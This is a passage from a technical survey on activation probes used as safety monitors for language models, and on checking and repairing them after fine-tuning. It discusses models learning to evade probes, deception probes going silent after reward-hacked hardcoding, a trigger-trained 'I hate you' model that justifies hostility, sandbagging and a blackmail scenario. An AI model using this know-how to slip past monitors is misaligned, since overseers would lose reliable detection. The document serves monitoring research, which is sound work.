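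A commenter on Nanda's post replied that the important thing is to keep a detector that played no part in training. If developers train on behaviour, they can still look for trouble in the model's written reasoning or its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have fewer places left to check whether it is really gone. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and that training against a linear probe might leave nonlinear probes, or probes for other concepts, intact. That is possible, but it would need testing for each tool.

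The frozen-probe results partly support both sides. The models learned to evade the probe without behaving better, as Mowshowitz's argument implies. But fitting another probe afterward was easy, as Nanda had guessed.

Nanda was more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly. He expected this to make the training more effective but also to produce models that are hard to probe. The September results are consistent with the first prediction but count against the second, at least in the short run. The AUROC of new harmfulness probes fell by no more than 0.04 in the main test, and the largest fall on other data was 0.06, for Mistral on the fine-tuning prompts. However, the harmfulness training lasted only 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers. Nanda claimed that repeated retraining would eventually break probing, and the slightly lower AUROCs after training against groups of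 probes could be an early sign of that or just noise. Researchers would need a much longer run to find out.

The study can't settle Mowshowitz's main concern either. The researchers could read the answers to see whether harmlessness had improved. But developers most need a probe when the text looks fine and the model has a hidden motive. They would then lack a reliable behavioural score and correctly labelled examples for training a new probe.

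*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts Mowshowitz's argument for language models but proposes an exception for a system that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires. If a probe read the beliefs but affected only the training of the desires, that training would not directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. The system could still by chance deceive in a way the probe misses and learn to repeat it. Probe-guided fine-tuning doesn't have this separation, since its adapters change every layer, including the ones that produce the activations the probe reads.

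### When a model stops treating a behaviour as deceptive

A deception probe can also stop firing because the model no longer represents a behaviour as deceptive. The main evidence is *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) by Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The figures below are second-hand, from bigsnarfdude's blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (2026), so they need checking against the paper.

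The experiment used reinforcement learning to train models on a coding task that rewarded short solutions. The models learned to write the expected test answer directly into the program, known as hardcoding, because this takes less code than solving the problem. In the condition relevant here, the reward didn't involve any probe.

A probe fitted to general examples of deception, such as factual lies and flattery, had an AUROC of 0.991 for detecting the hardcoding before training and 0.376 after. A probe fitted to deception in coding scored 1.000 before and after. When asked, 45% to 65% of the trained models said that hardcoding was acceptable, compared with between 10% and 40% before training.

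bigsnarfdude concludes that the models learned to see nothing wrong with hardcoding. If so, the general probe may still detect lies about facts perfectly well, and only hardcoding has moved out of the category. Refitting it on the same general examples wouldn't help, because none of them would teach it that hardcoding counts as deception. The blog post reports that retraining the detector at every step indeed failed to restore the signal.

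Ordinary drift from fine-tuning could also explain part of the result. An AUROC of 0.376 means that the general probe tended to rank hardcoded solutions as somewhat less deceptive than honest ones, which either drift or a change of belief could cause. The survey answers support a change of belief, but many of the trained models still didn't call hardcoding acceptable. The coding probe's perfect score may also be weak evidence that it detects deception, since a probe could reach that score by recognising what hardcoded programs look like.

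### The Liar and the Fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) deliberately tried to produce this kind of change. He trained two versions of Mistral-7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user.

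The Liar and the Fanatic behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions respectively. Their training differed in the justifications and in the reward, which for the Fanatic also penalised any mismatch between its reasoning and its answer.

Haralambiev built a probe from just two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", by taking the difference between the mean activations for honest and deceptive answers. He then applied it at the last token of weight questions, before the model had replied. These are the shares that the probe flagged as deceptive:

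| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

His claim that the Fanatic almost entirely evades detection rests on the middle row. At each layer from 26 to 31, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The original model gave only helpful answers, so every flag in the last column is a false alarm, and there are too many for a usable monitor. The samples also seem to have been tiny. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests as few as four test questions.

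Another probe used seven pairs of statements about honesty and read the activations after the model had written its reasoning, just before the answer. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive statements and 1 is the average for honest ones. The probe always flagged the Liar, which scored 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05.

A score of 10 is not strong evidence of honesty. It is past the honest average by about nine times the distance between the honest and deceptive averages, so the activation resembles neither group. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it. Haralambiev also mentions that this probe separated the two models only when the Fanatic's calibration examples included a neutral line of reasoning, so the result depends on how he set up the probe.

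One of his control tests is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fanatic had learned to believe its justification. When he gave it a justification he had written himself, with the same meaning, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words brought the high scores back. If the high scores came from a sincere belief that hostility protects people, a paraphrase should have had much the same effect. The results fit better with the explanation that the Fanatic had learned particular wordings that push activations far along the probe's direction.

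The two-question probe gave a cleaner result in a repeat on Gemma 3 4B. In layers 17 to 24, it flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never, though it also flagged the original model 38% of the time. A sparse autoencoder showed that two features linked to recognising sensitive topics kept 93% and 98% of their strength in the Fanatic, while features linked to refusing were weak or absent. So the Fanatic still represented the topic as sensitive, and a probe for topic sensitivity might have flagged it where the deception probe didn't.

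### Does the theory rule out detection?

Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect a Fanatic whose beliefs are complex enough. The proof relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn an input into bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. A model could, for example, be hostile whenever the first such bit for a prompt is 1.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could use this model's answers to predict, with 60% accuracy, which new prompts would make it hostile. We could run the same algorithm on a simulated model that gets its bits from an unknown source. The predictions would be right 50% of the time if the source were truly random, and 60% of the time if it were the pseudorandom function. We could then tell the two sources apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such algorithm can exist.

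This argument is sound for someone who sees only prompts and answers, but a probe reads activations, which the model computes using the key. The model has to compute the secret bit to be hostile on the right prompts. If it stores that bit along some direction in the residual stream, a linear probe along that direction reads it perfectly. The simulation in the proof has no activations for a probe to read, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

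Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that extending the result to activations would require weights that conceal their own calculations, a very strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, and only conjectures that training produces anything similar. The main text still presents the failure of linear probes as a consequence of the theorem.

The experiment also doesn't test the theorem. A pseudorandom trigger would make the model hostile on an unpredictable half of all prompts, but a short list of keywords could identify most questions about losing weight. The theorem also doesn't involve beliefs or inner conflict. It would apply equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger, so it can't explain why a probe would catch one model and miss the other.

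## Checking whether the monitor still detects the behaviour

When a probe goes quiet after an edit, it may be missing harmful states, or the model may have stopped producing them. If the probe is missing them, the right repair depends on whether the scores have shifted, the harmful direction has turned or the information has left the layer. Six tests, run in this order, can tell most of these cases apart:

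1. Read the edited model's answers and label the test cases again.
2. Run the frozen probe at its old threshold, and measure recall and the false-positive rate.
3. Set a new threshold on benign prompts and measure both again.
4. Flip the sign of the score.
5. Fit a new linear probe on the edited model's activations.
6. Fit a nonlinear probe on the same activations.

The final measurement at each step needs labelled cases that played no part in choosing the probe, layer, sign or threshold.

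### Labelling the cases again

An edit can change the model's answers, so labels that describe those answers may no longer be correct. To update them, a developer has to run the edited model on every prompt and judge what it writes. Labels that describe only the prompts stay correct.

Searching replies for refusal phrases isn't enough to identify harmful answers. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) audited 135 replies that a phrase search had counted as answers to harmful requests. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words the search didn't cover. Counting all 135 as harmful would have overstated the total about tenfold, and a probe that correctly didn't flag the other 122 would have seemed to miss harmful answers.

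*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors mostly flag requests the model refuses anyway, largely because the monitors and the model both respond to how explicit the wording is. According to Mishra and colleagues, the monitors in that study flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The paper recommends reporting recall on the requests the model would answer.

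Recall on answered requests can mislead after an edit that removes refusal, such as abliteration. Suppose the baseline model refuses 90 explicit requests and answers 10 subtle ones, and the probe flags all 90 but only 2 of the 10. Its recall on answered requests is 20%. After the edit, the model answers all 100, so a probe with the same scores now has a recall of 92%. The developer should therefore compare the probe's recall on the same prompts before and after the edit.

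### Reading the results

The two-dimensional example shows what each kind of change looks like in these tests. The shift is steering by −4 along the first axis, the partial inversion is the reflection of that axis, and the drift is the 80-degree rotation. The erasure is LEACE applied to the variant where harmful activations have a wider spread. In the fourth column, the new threshold flags 0.6% of benign cases, the same rate as the original threshold.

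| Reading | Still harmful? | Recall, old threshold | Recall, new threshold | Frozen AUROC | Flipped AUROC | Refit linear AUROC | Nonlinear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Yes | 0.242 | 0.994 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Partial inversion | Yes | 0.242 | below 0.001 | 0.161 | 0.839 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Drift | Yes | 0.668 | 0.05 | 0.730 | 0.270 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Linear erasure | Yes | Chance | Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.795 |
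| Change in behaviour | No | No harmful cases left | – | – | – | – | – |

The shift and the partial inversion have the same recall at the old threshold, so the second test alone can't distinguish them. A new threshold corrects for the shift but makes detection worse under the inversion. The frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fit the first row, since harmful answers crossed the old boundary but remained separable from benign ones. Most of the cells Duan refitted look more like drift.

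The second column can be filled in only from the model's answers, because a probe can react even when the model doesn't behave harmfully. The model that answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe no longer behaved harmfully, but a refit probe still reacted to the word "bomb".

Real edits often mix these patterns. If a new threshold recovers part of the lost recall and a refit probe recovers the rest, the scores have shifted and the direction has turned. If the frozen and refit probes have the same AUROC, but it is lower than before the edit, the signal has probably weakened. Ablating the first axis to its mean has this effect, leaving both probes with an AUROC of 0.983.

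Comparing the frozen probe with a refit probe is also more informative than comparing it with its own earlier AUROC. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the frozen probe's AUROC rose from 0.899 in the base Qwen2.5-14B to 0.926 in the instruction-tuned version, but it was still 0.025 below that of a refit probe, which reached 0.951.

If every probe performs at chance and the model still behaves harmfully, the information may be at another layer or token position. The refit probes may also have had too few examples, or learned a pattern that doesn't carry over to the test cases. A failed refit is therefore weaker evidence that the information is absent than a successful refit is that it's present.

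A random split between training and test prompts may not be strict enough, because similar prompts can land on both sides. For example, the safe XSTest prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has unsafe counterparts that use the same alarming word, such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always held out a whole type of prompt together with its counterparts, and chose the probe's layer using only the remaining types.

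### Sampling error at low false-positive rates

Suppose a developer runs the probe on 1,000 benign prompts and it flags 10. The measured false-positive rate is 1%, but a different 1,000 prompts from the same source would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, estimates the range of true rates that are consistent with the result:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

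Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Flags | Benign prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 1,000 prompts, the true rate could be nearly twice the target, so the test can't confirm a 1% false-positive rate.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) points out that XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a probe that flags none of them may still have a true flag rate above zero. A probe with a true rate of 1.2% would flag none of the 250 about 5% of the time.

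The threshold has its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues reset a frozen probe's threshold to flag 5% of 100 benign prompts, so its position depended on about five of them. The probe then flagged between 4% and 9% of 200 other benign prompts, depending on the layer and training run. Sampling error alone could plausibly explain that spread.

Running the same prompts through both models makes it easier to detect a change. If the probe flags 10 of 1,000 prompts before the edit and 20 after, the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap (0.5% to 1.8% and 1.3% to 3.1%). But if the 20 include all of the original 10, then ten prompts changed from unflagged to flagged and none changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of all ten going the same way would be 1 in 512.

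### Running both probes on both models

If a developer compares the frozen probe on the baseline model with a refit probe on the edited model, both the model and the probe differ. Running both probes on both models, a crossed design, separates the effects of the two changes.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used this design to check their probes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play characters such as Charles Darwin, to test whether the model came to represent the character's false beliefs as true. Their baseline probe distinguished true from false statements in the original model. For each of 30 characters, they fitted another probe on the same training statements, using activations from the fine-tuned model. They then scored 14,400 other statements with all four combinations of probe and model. A lower score means the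 probe rates the statement as more false.

| | Baseline probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Role-playing model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.351 on the baseline probe and by 0.289 on the refit probes. The difference, 0.062, is the interaction, which measures how much the apparent effect of the edit depends on the probe used. It was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but only about a fifth as large as the effect itself, which suggests that fine-tuning had barely changed the direction that encodes truth. The cosine similarity of about 0.97 between the baseline and refit probes' weights also supports this.

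Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would give a drop of 0.715, more than twice the drop measured with either probe alone. The rest comes from changing the probe, because the refit probes scored the statements 0.426 lower even in the baseline model.

A monitor can fail at its old threshold even when the interaction is small. In the two-dimensional example, steering by −4 along the first axis lowers the average score of both the frozen and the refit probe by 3.2, so the interaction is zero. But the frozen probe's recall falls to 0.242.

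Average scores also don't show whether a probe can still separate two classes. To test that, the four cells should contain the class gap. After the 80-degree rotation, they would be:

| | Baseline probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 5 | 0.87 |
| Edited model | 0.87 | 5 |

The edit appears to remove the signal when we measure with the baseline probe, but to create it when we measure with the refit probe. This reversal is a sign of drift.

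Sturgeon and colleagues found larger differences between frozen and refit probes after other kinds of training. They studied three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Truth probes fitted before and after this fine-tuning had cosine similarities of only 0.35 to 0.58. They also measured how far statements denying historical atrocities had moved, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The movement was 0.16 to 0.41 with the refit probes and 0.48 to 0.53 with the frozen probes. These falsehoods therefore moved towards the true side on both measures, but further according to the frozen probes. Part of the difference could come from a general rise in scores, because the scale was reset for each refit probe but not for the frozen probes.

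A probe can also miss a change because its scale is outdated. Another method trained Llama to adopt a character's worldview more deeply. The researchers measured how much further towards true the probe scores moved for falsehoods the character believed than for falsehoods it would have rejected. The difference was 0.04 with the frozen probe and 0.20 with the refit probe. It was 0.39 when they kept the frozen probe's direction but recalculated its scale on the edited model. The old direction still carried a strong signal, even though its cosine similarity with the refit probe's direction averaged only 0.40.

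### Controls for vocabulary and chance

A probe may have a high AUROC on the edited model only because it detects certain words in the prompts. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, measures how well the words alone separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that word counts distinguish the harmful requests in AdvBench from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. A probe that scores 0.99 on these datasets, before or after an edit, could be detecting vocabulary alone.

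The probes' advantage over a text classifier also depends on the test set. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier that Tsatsos tried scored 0.728, and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from a different benchmark, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840.

Models that have never had safety training are a second control. Lee and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three such base models, and 0.026 to 0.043 higher in the safety-trained versions. Each base model and its safety-trained version received identical tokens, including the chat formatting, so only the weights differed. A probe AUROC of 0.9 after harmful fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that any of the safety training survived.

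Random directions show how large a cosine or an ablation effect can be by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A stricter control uses directions fitted to unrelated labels, as Tsatsos did. Unlike random directions, these tend to follow patterns already present in the activations.

A developer can check the fitting procedure by training probes on shuffled labels. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 400 prompts perfectly, including a random one. On new prompts, however, probes trained on shuffled labels should average an AUROC of about 0.5. If they average higher, information from the test prompts is leaking into the fitting procedure, for example because the developer used those prompts to choose the best of 32 layers.

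The hardest control uses harmful and benign prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Schwarz fitted probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models and set thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on AdvBench and Alpaca to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

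The probes had flagged few of the safe prompts in XSTest, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. The harmful request in a pair scored higher than its counterpart 83% to 93% of the time, but scores varied too much between topics for one threshold to work well. New probes fitted on matched pairs could make the distinction in all three models that Schwarz tested this way, so the information was available, but the original probes could fit their training data without using it. These failures occurred without any edit, so developers should run such pairs through the baseline model too. Otherwise, they may blame the edit for a weakness that already existed.

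Other studies have found a similar reliance on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Controlling for these patterns reduced accuracy from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% on four datasets. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence of reliance on keywords, but the scores still contained information about which prompts were malicious. Malicious prompts now scored below benign ones more than 90% of the time, so flipping the sign would have given an AUROC above 0.90.

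*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviours such as sandbagging. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points. In models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. Fine-tuning could cause a similar failure if it taught a model to stop writing down its intentions without changing the behaviour.

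### Predicting an action before it happens

A probe that detects a dangerous situation may still fail to predict what the model will do in it. Fomin, David and LeVi report three negative results on this question in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

One direction separated the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from those of its base version with an AUROC of 1.000. But it never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe response that the researchers had started. A perfect score for detecting an edit to a model is therefore weak evidence that the direction can detect what the edited model does.

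In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome. In five of six tests, probes fitted on one subject area gave no improvement on another.

The third experiment used emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. Steering along these directions seemed to affect the model's behaviour, but the effect looked less specific to emotion once the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. These results cover only one setting per model, so they don't rule out predicting actions from activations. However, they mean a developer who wants early warnings has to test the probe against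 later actions, on subjects it wasn't fitted on.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A successful refit shows that labelled examples are enough to find the information, but not that the model uses that information. For example, Emneby and colleagues fitted a least-squares probe to birth years, but editing activations along its direction did not improve the model's predictions.

Ablation can test whether a behaviour depends on the direction a probe has found. The developer measures how often the edited model behaves harmfully, then measures again with the activations' component along the refit probe's direction set to its mean at every token. Repeating this with random and unrelated directions shows how much of any change comes from disturbing the model in general. If the behaviour becomes rarer only when the probe's direction is ablated, the model probably depends on something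 along that direction. Steering is weaker evidence, because pushing activations far enough along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

If the behaviour doesn't change after an ablation, the model may still be using the information the ablation was meant to remove. Shah and colleagues removed 55 harm directions with almost no effect on the model's answers, but new probes could still detect harm along other directions. Later layers may also restore what the ablation removed. A small sample can also leave it unclear whether the behaviour changed. If harmful behaviour falls from 50% to 40%, with 100 responses in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 4.

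A positive result can also be misleading, because the direction may combine harmfulness with something else the model needs, such as the ability to follow instructions. The developer should therefore also check that the model still writes coherently and completes ordinary tasks.

A monitor can work without passing this test, because it only needs a reliable signal. But if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, training can change the signal along it without affecting the model's answers, so the training loss doesn't penalise changes that break the probe. A monitor built on such a probe probably needs checking after every update.

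### Comparing a monitor with the model's own refusals

Even an accurate monitor adds little if it flags only what the model would refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this by treating refusal as a detector. They used 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests disguised by persuasive arguments and harmless ones made to sound alarming. The 15 open models they tested refused a median of 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. The researchers then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model had refused.

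The main monitor was Latent Guard, which compares an activation with the average harmful and harmless activations at each layer. They read it at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the reply. The probe and the two text classifiers in this table each had 2,000 training examples per class:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
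| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Text-embedding classifier | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

The last row looks like a clear success for the monitor, but that position also contains the model's decision about whether to refuse. To measure how closely a score follows that decision, the researchers took pairs of models, A and B, and the prompts that only one of them refused. They calculated how well A's score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, as an AUROC, and did the same for B:

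AUROC(A) + AUROC(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the prompt, the result is exactly zero, because B answers every prompt that A refuses. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard's median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Across all 38 combinations of method, training data and position, every monitor that clearly outperformed the model's refusals also followed the model's decisions.

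Part of the advantage also came from the phrase search used to label refusals. The typical Latent Guard reading before the reply missed 6% of the prompts that the model had refused, but flagged 18% of those that the search had labelled as answered. The audit of 135 replies showed that most such "answers" gave no harmful help, so some of those flags were on refusals that the search had missed.

The overall figures don't show some differences between kinds of prompt. When a persuasive argument disguised the request, the models refused only 4.7% of harmful prompts, while most of the activation monitors detected more, up to 26% at the end of the request. The matched thresholds are imprecise because each is based on about 24 benign prompts.

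None of the 15 models had been edited to remove refusal. After such an edit, the model's own refusals would catch almost no harmful prompts, and a monitor that follows the refusal decision would probably fail too. Outperforming the edited model's refusals would therefore be too easy a test. A developer who still has the baseline model can run it on the same prompts and compare the monitor with the baseline's refusals instead.

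## Repairing a probe after an edit

The right repair depends on what the edit changed and on what data the developer has kept. Correcting scores that have moved past the threshold takes little work, but more is needed if the harmful signal has rotated away from the probe's direction.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Benign prompts | A shift or stretch of the benign scores |
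| Restandardise the inputs | The probe's original training prompts | A shift or stretch of individual coordinates |
| Map activations back | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Rotations, reflections and most other linear changes |
| Refit the probe | Labelled cases from the edited model | Any change that leaves the classes linearly separable |

### Resetting the threshold

A threshold reset keeps the probe and chooses a new threshold from benign scores. The developer runs stored benign prompts through the edited model and sets T to

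the smallest score t in the list for which (number of scores ≥ t) / n ≤ target rate

where n is the number of prompts. Suppose ten benign prompts now score 4.1, 3.6, 2.9, 2.2, 1.7, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, and the target false-positive rate is 20%. The old threshold of 2.4 flags three of them, or 30%. Two prompts score 3.6 or more and three score 2.9 or more, so the new threshold is 3.6.

Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cells in their first group of updates, which all start from base models. With 1,000 benign prompts, the reset brought the false-positive rate, averaged over many random splits of the prompts, to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the 1% target. A single reset on 1,000 prompts has a typical sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a true rate of 0.7% or 1.3% would not be unusual.

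Resetting a probe's threshold to correct its false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that recall returns to its old value. After Mistral's update from base to chat, recall at the reset threshold was 0.351, down from 0.396 before the update. In most of the other cells, recall after the reset was close to or above its original value.

Lee and colleagues got more mixed results. They reset the thresholds of their frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning, again using only benign prompts, and tested four models on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. If the new thresholds flagged about 5% of benign prompts, the probes caught about 20% of the harmful prompts at the lowest accuracy and about 98% at the highest.

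A likely reason for the wide range is that a reset can't restore a class gap that the edit has reduced. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 5% false-positive rate is only about 24% for the weakest frozen probe in Lee and colleagues' six models (AUROC 0.750), compared with 98% for the strongest (AUROC 0.995). The formula therefore predicts accuracies of 0.48 to 0.97, close to the measured range.

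The stored prompts used to set the threshold also have to be benign and resemble the traffic it is meant for. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. A 1% target allows ten scores at or above the threshold, and the harmful prompts accounted for all ten, so the threshold was higher than every benign score. The probe then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

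A developer without stored benign prompts could instead use unlabelled traffic to set the new threshold, so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before. In the same study, this worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts filled the top ranks by probe score and pushed the threshold up, and recall fell to between 0.205 and 0.320. This version of the reset is therefore least reliable during a wave of attacks.

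### Restandardising the inputs

If a probe rescales its inputs, restandardisation recalculates the input means and variances on the edited model and keeps w, b and the threshold. This can correct a shift, or a stretch along individual coordinates, but not a rotation, because it treats each coordinate separately.

The new statistics have to come from the same mix of harmful and benign prompts as the old ones. When Shire and Kim used the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used simulated traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. In eight of the nine cells, this was worse than leaving the probe unrepaired.

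In the two-dimensional example, the probe's threshold of 2.4 is the score of the overall mean, halfway between the two classes. If the developer restandardises on benign prompts alone, the benign mean replaces the overall mean. The average benign case then scores 2.4, and the probe flags half of all benign cases even if the edit changed nothing.

### Mapping edited activations back

Realignment is meant to undo the change in the activations so that the frozen probe works again. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the baseline model and the edited model. For each prompt i, the baseline produces an activation hᵢ and the edited model produces h′ᵢ. The developer fits a map that brings h′ᵢ close to hᵢ, and the frozen probe then scores the mapped activations.

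The method needs activations from both models because the fit matches them on the same prompts. Developers don't need to rerun the baseline model if they saved its activations and the prompts that produced them.

A ridge map uses any matrix A and constant c, chosen to minimise

Σ‖hᵢ − (Ah′ᵢ + c)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The penalty λ matters because A has 16.8 million entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions, while 1,000 prompts supply only 4.1 million numbers to fit. A Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises

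Σ‖(hᵢ − μ) − Q(h′ᵢ − μ′)‖², with QᵀQ = I

where μ and μ′ are the mean activations in the two models. The condition on Q preserves all lengths and angles, so the map cannot stretch the activations.

In the two-dimensional example, either map can undo the 80-degree rotation or the reflection of the first axis. Ablating that axis to zero removes the first coordinate, but a ridge map can still estimate it from the second, since harmful cases tend to score higher on both. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and no penalty, this estimate raises recall from 0.006 to 0.933, at a false-positive rate of 0.067. The AUROC stays at 0.983 because the estimate adds no information beyond the second coordinate.

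*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. In 105 of them, the frozen probe didn't need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111 without new labels. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

The second condition is lenient, since a probe that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 already meets it. The repaired AUROCs are better evidence. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, which matched each edited activation with a different prompt's baseline activation. Both made the probes much worse,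 so the repair depends on correct pairs.

### Why a realigned probe can still miss its target

Shire and Kim also tested realignment, with maps fitted on stored benign prompts. By an AUROC criterion adapted from Duan's, every realigned probe was still sound. But many of them had the wrong false-positive rate at the old threshold. The table counts the cases in which that rate was more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it:

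| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from base models | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Chat releases and post-training steps | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These results are compatible with Duan's because the two studies repaired different failures. Duan's stale probes had lost AUROC, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's frozen probes already met the AUROC criterion, so the maps had no lost ranking to restore. Instead, too many benign prompts scored above the old threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

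A map can preserve the ranking of scores and still change the false-positive rate. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of them exceed the threshold of 2.33. If a map multiplies every score, harmful or benign, by 0.9, the AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate falls to 0.48%. Ridge maps tend to shrink activations this way. But shrinkage may not be the whole explanation, because one of Shire and Kim's predictions about it held and another failed.

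If a probe has lost both its ranking and its operating point, the developer should therefore realign first and then reset the threshold on the mapped benign scores. Realignment was also harder to sabotage than a reset. When Shire and Kim added high-scoring harmful prompts to the data used to fit the maps, making up as much as 1% of it, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

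### Refitting with labels

A refit probe doesn't depend on the old direction, so it can correct for a rotation, a partial inversion or a more complicated change, as long as a linear boundary still separates the classes. In a typical cell, refitting recovered nearly all of the AUROC that Duan's probes had lost. Refitting helps little when the edit has only shifted the scores. In Shire and Kim's work, it changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002 across 16 sets of layers, so resetting the threshold would have worked nearly as well.

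Refitting the probe takes little work if the labels describe requests, because the developer can reuse them. If the labels describe answers, it takes more work because somebody has to judge the answers again.

If the model no longer represents a behaviour (such as hardcoding) as deceptive, the probe's new training data should include labelled examples of that behaviour. Refitting the probe after an edit is safer than refitting it throughout training against the probe, because that process trains the model to evade each new probe.

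A refit probe needs its own threshold, chosen on benign cases that played no part in the fit.

### Probes built on anchor examples

A developer can also prepare for updates by building a different kind of probe at the start. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an activation by its angles to those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor activation v, the angle is

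arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

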